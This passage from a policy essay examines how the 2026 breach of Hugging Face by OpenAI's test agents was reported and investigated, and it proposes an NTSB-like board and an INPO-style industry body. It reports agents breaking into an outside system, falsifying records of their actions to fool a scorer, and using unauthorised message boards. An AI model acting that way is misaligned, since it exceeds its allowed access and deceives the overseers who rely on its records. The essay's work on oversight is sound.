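| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police if the danger is imminent |
| Near misses | Only as background to a report on a serious incident | No, although the deception category doesn't require harm |
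| Internal use | Unclear for a model that the company has never released | Yes, and large developers also send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI arguably didn't have to report the break-in under California's law, or under the New York and Illinois laws, which use the same definition.

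Three of the four categories require injury, death or enormous damage, so they didn't apply. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The outside investigators later found that some agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions. This strengthens the case that the agents deceived their developer, but their stated aim was to fool an automatic scorer, and it is still debatable whether the incident showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

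Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to start investigations, yet a company may need to investigate before it can tell whether an incident shows greater risk. Even when an incident is reportable, the company has to provide little more than a date and a brief summary. They would make companies report unexpected behaviour and failed safeguards before anyone is hurt. A company dealing with an emergency could send a short notice first and the details later. Ziosi and colleagues, who support California's approach, also want the state to get enough information about serious incidents.

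In Europe, whether OpenAI had to report the incident may depend on which model was responsible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. The AI Act mainly concerns models on the market, so OpenAI's clearest duty to report may have come from the small share of agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

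### Who investigated the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and contacted the FBI. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing a review with outside advisers. OpenAI (2026) updated the announcement to name the security company CrowdStrike as one of the advisers. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine how the agents had behaved.

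OpenAI gave a public talk about the incident on 5 August. On 26 August it published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood published a separate 91-page analysis, according to Fortune (2026). Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist did that analysis over six days at OpenAI's offices.

The investigators had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice because the first sets of data were incomplete. They substantially revised their report each time, and would have published a much poorer one under the original plan. To check the final set, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

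In a July proposal, METR had described what a full investigation would need (summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). The table compares those needs with what the investigators got and what a board with powers like the NTSB's could have required.

| | METR's July proposal | What the investigators had | What a board could have required |
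|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model | Preservation of the main model, and a chance to test it |
| Records | Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching | Preservation of all records, and its own searches |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers | Testimony, including from managers |
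| Training | Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope | The training records |
| Remedies | Judge whether the planned changes address the causes | Outside the agreed scope | The company's plans, and public recommendations |
| Publication | Share the findings | OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't public | A report whose contents the board decides |

Investigators need access to the model because they can't tell from a harmful act alone what caused it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that when researchers have looked into worrying behaviour by models, they have mostly found benign explanations. To tell whether a model misunderstood an instruction or tends to break rules more generally, an investigator has to change the instruction and run the model again. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers didn't have access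 to the main model either.

The investigation was still valuable. OpenAI provided unredacted transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and METR took no payment for the work. The report also opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had not removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

But OpenAI and the investigators had agreed that the investigation would not cover whether the safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. It also did not cover the unauthorised message boards that OpenAI's agents had been using during training since May. Fortune (2026) reports that the policy specialist Peter Wildeford said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation this way.

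The investigators had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of it. They found errors in its analysis and said they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The hospital would have the same problem if it used a second copy of its model as a checker. A board with more time and staff could use several different models and read more of the evidence itself.

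### What a board would add

Members of Congress tried to fill the gaps by writing letters. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its own report. Another Senate letter, published by Capitol Releases, included a question about whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. Rep. Casar's office released a letter objecting that OpenAI hadn't handed over the logs he had requested. Such letters can embarrass a company, but congressional offices seldom have the engineers to interpret a thousand transcripts.

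In a Guardian article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Arnold and Llerena say that, as far as they know, everyone who had examined the incident had OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in groups such as METR. Its investigations would begin only when clear triggers were met and would be limited to the incident.

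A bill of 18 November 2026 would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the board would have no enforcement powers and its reviews wouldn't assign liability. In these respects it resembles the NTSB, but it would sit inside the government's cybersecurity agency, which might make that agency harder to criticise. A statute would at least protect the board from ending the way the Cyber Safety Review Board did. To improve on that board's work, it would also need the power to demand evidence.

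Investigators also need reliable records. Pilots can't alter an airliner's flight recordings, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries made by AI agents, apparently as small trials, in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. In October METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record AI systems' actions as security-critical. A board could recommend a common standard for these tools after its first few investigations.

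OpenAI's report includes a plan for better monitoring and a central process for responding to incidents. In October, an employee from METR and another from Redwood published the results of three weeks of testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which they found several new weaknesses. This follow-up was useful, but it required OpenAI's consent. OpenAI also has no duty to answer outside recommendations in writing, whereas the Department of Transportation must answer the NTSB's.

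### An INPO for AI

In the October 2026 Live Science article, the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj proposes that AI companies copy the nuclear industry by evaluating each other's models before release, sharing safety information securely, agreeing on limits for certain capabilities and letting independent auditors check compliance. The government would stay in the background as the enforcer. A month earlier, a member of INPO's advisory board had made a similar case in the Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), arguing that INPO works partly because it concentrates on learning and leaves punishment to others.

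AI companies meet some of the conditions that made INPO effective. They share an interest in avoiding a disaster, since one company's accident could lead to restrictions on all of them. There are also few enough leading companies that their heads could meet in one room, where a bad grade would embarrass a company's head in front of the others.

The threat from government is weaker for AI companies than it was for nuclear operators. INPO's members knew that the NRC could close a plant, but the Los Angeles Times article suggests that the American government may have lost the ability to intervene credibly in AI. Officials restricted some models in the summer of 2026, but the restrictions lasted only weeks. An INPO for AI would therefore need a law that let a regulator act when a member ignored a bad inspection.

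AI companies also have more to lose by sharing information than electricity companies did in 1979. Most American electricity companies then had a local monopoly, so an engineer from Ohio could tell staff at a Georgia plant everything she knew without losing her employer a customer. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and an inspector from a rival might learn how a company trains its models. The Los Angeles Times article suggests hiring engineers who care about safety instead of borrowing the companies' best staff. That would protect secrets better, but the inspectors might gradually lose touch with current methods.

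Nuclear inspectors could also rely on more agreement about good practice than exists for AI. Reactors change slowly, and well-run control rooms look much alike from state to state. Nobody can yet grade an AI company from 1 to 5 on whether its model will behave well in untested situations.

The institute could start with something narrower, such as how companies isolate the systems in which they test agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all had agents break into outside systems. The problem is similar at each company, and describing a better-isolated test environment would reveal little about how to train a model. Inspectors could ask to see the last ten near misses and what the company changed after each one. OpenAI missed several warning signs before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An outsider who asked to see the company's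 near misses in June might have noticed them.

### Secrecy, liability and competition

Companies have good reasons not to publish some details. A full account of an attack could help someone repeat it, and an agent's transcript may reveal how the company trained it. An investigator can still see everything and publish only the cause and the recommendations. METR and Redwood's statement about redactions is worth copying, because readers can learn from it whether the missing parts matter. But the investigating body should make the final decision about what to remove, after hearing the company's objections.

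Fear of lawsuits is harder to deal with, and it already discourages some companies from looking for hazards. The NTSB's rule is a reasonable compromise because it keeps the agency's conclusions out of court but allows the facts to be used as evidence. A patient harmed after the hospital's agent moved her appointment could still use the booking records to sue. If reporting an incident also protected the underlying facts, companies would have a reason to report every incident just to keep the evidence out of court.

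Bhardwaj accepts that companies could use an industry body to form a cartel, slow down rivals or avoid binding rules. The law could reduce this risk by letting companies share information about incidents and safeguards but not about prices or release dates. The body could also give outsiders seats on its board and admit small developers for a fee they can afford.

Voluntary reporting is also unfair to the companies that do it because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, they attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. OpenAI's 37 pages gave senators many details to ask about, while a rival that had a similar breach and published nothing would have received no letters. Requiring every large developer to report would remove the advantage of staying silent. For less serious incidents, the government could publish combined figures without naming the companies.
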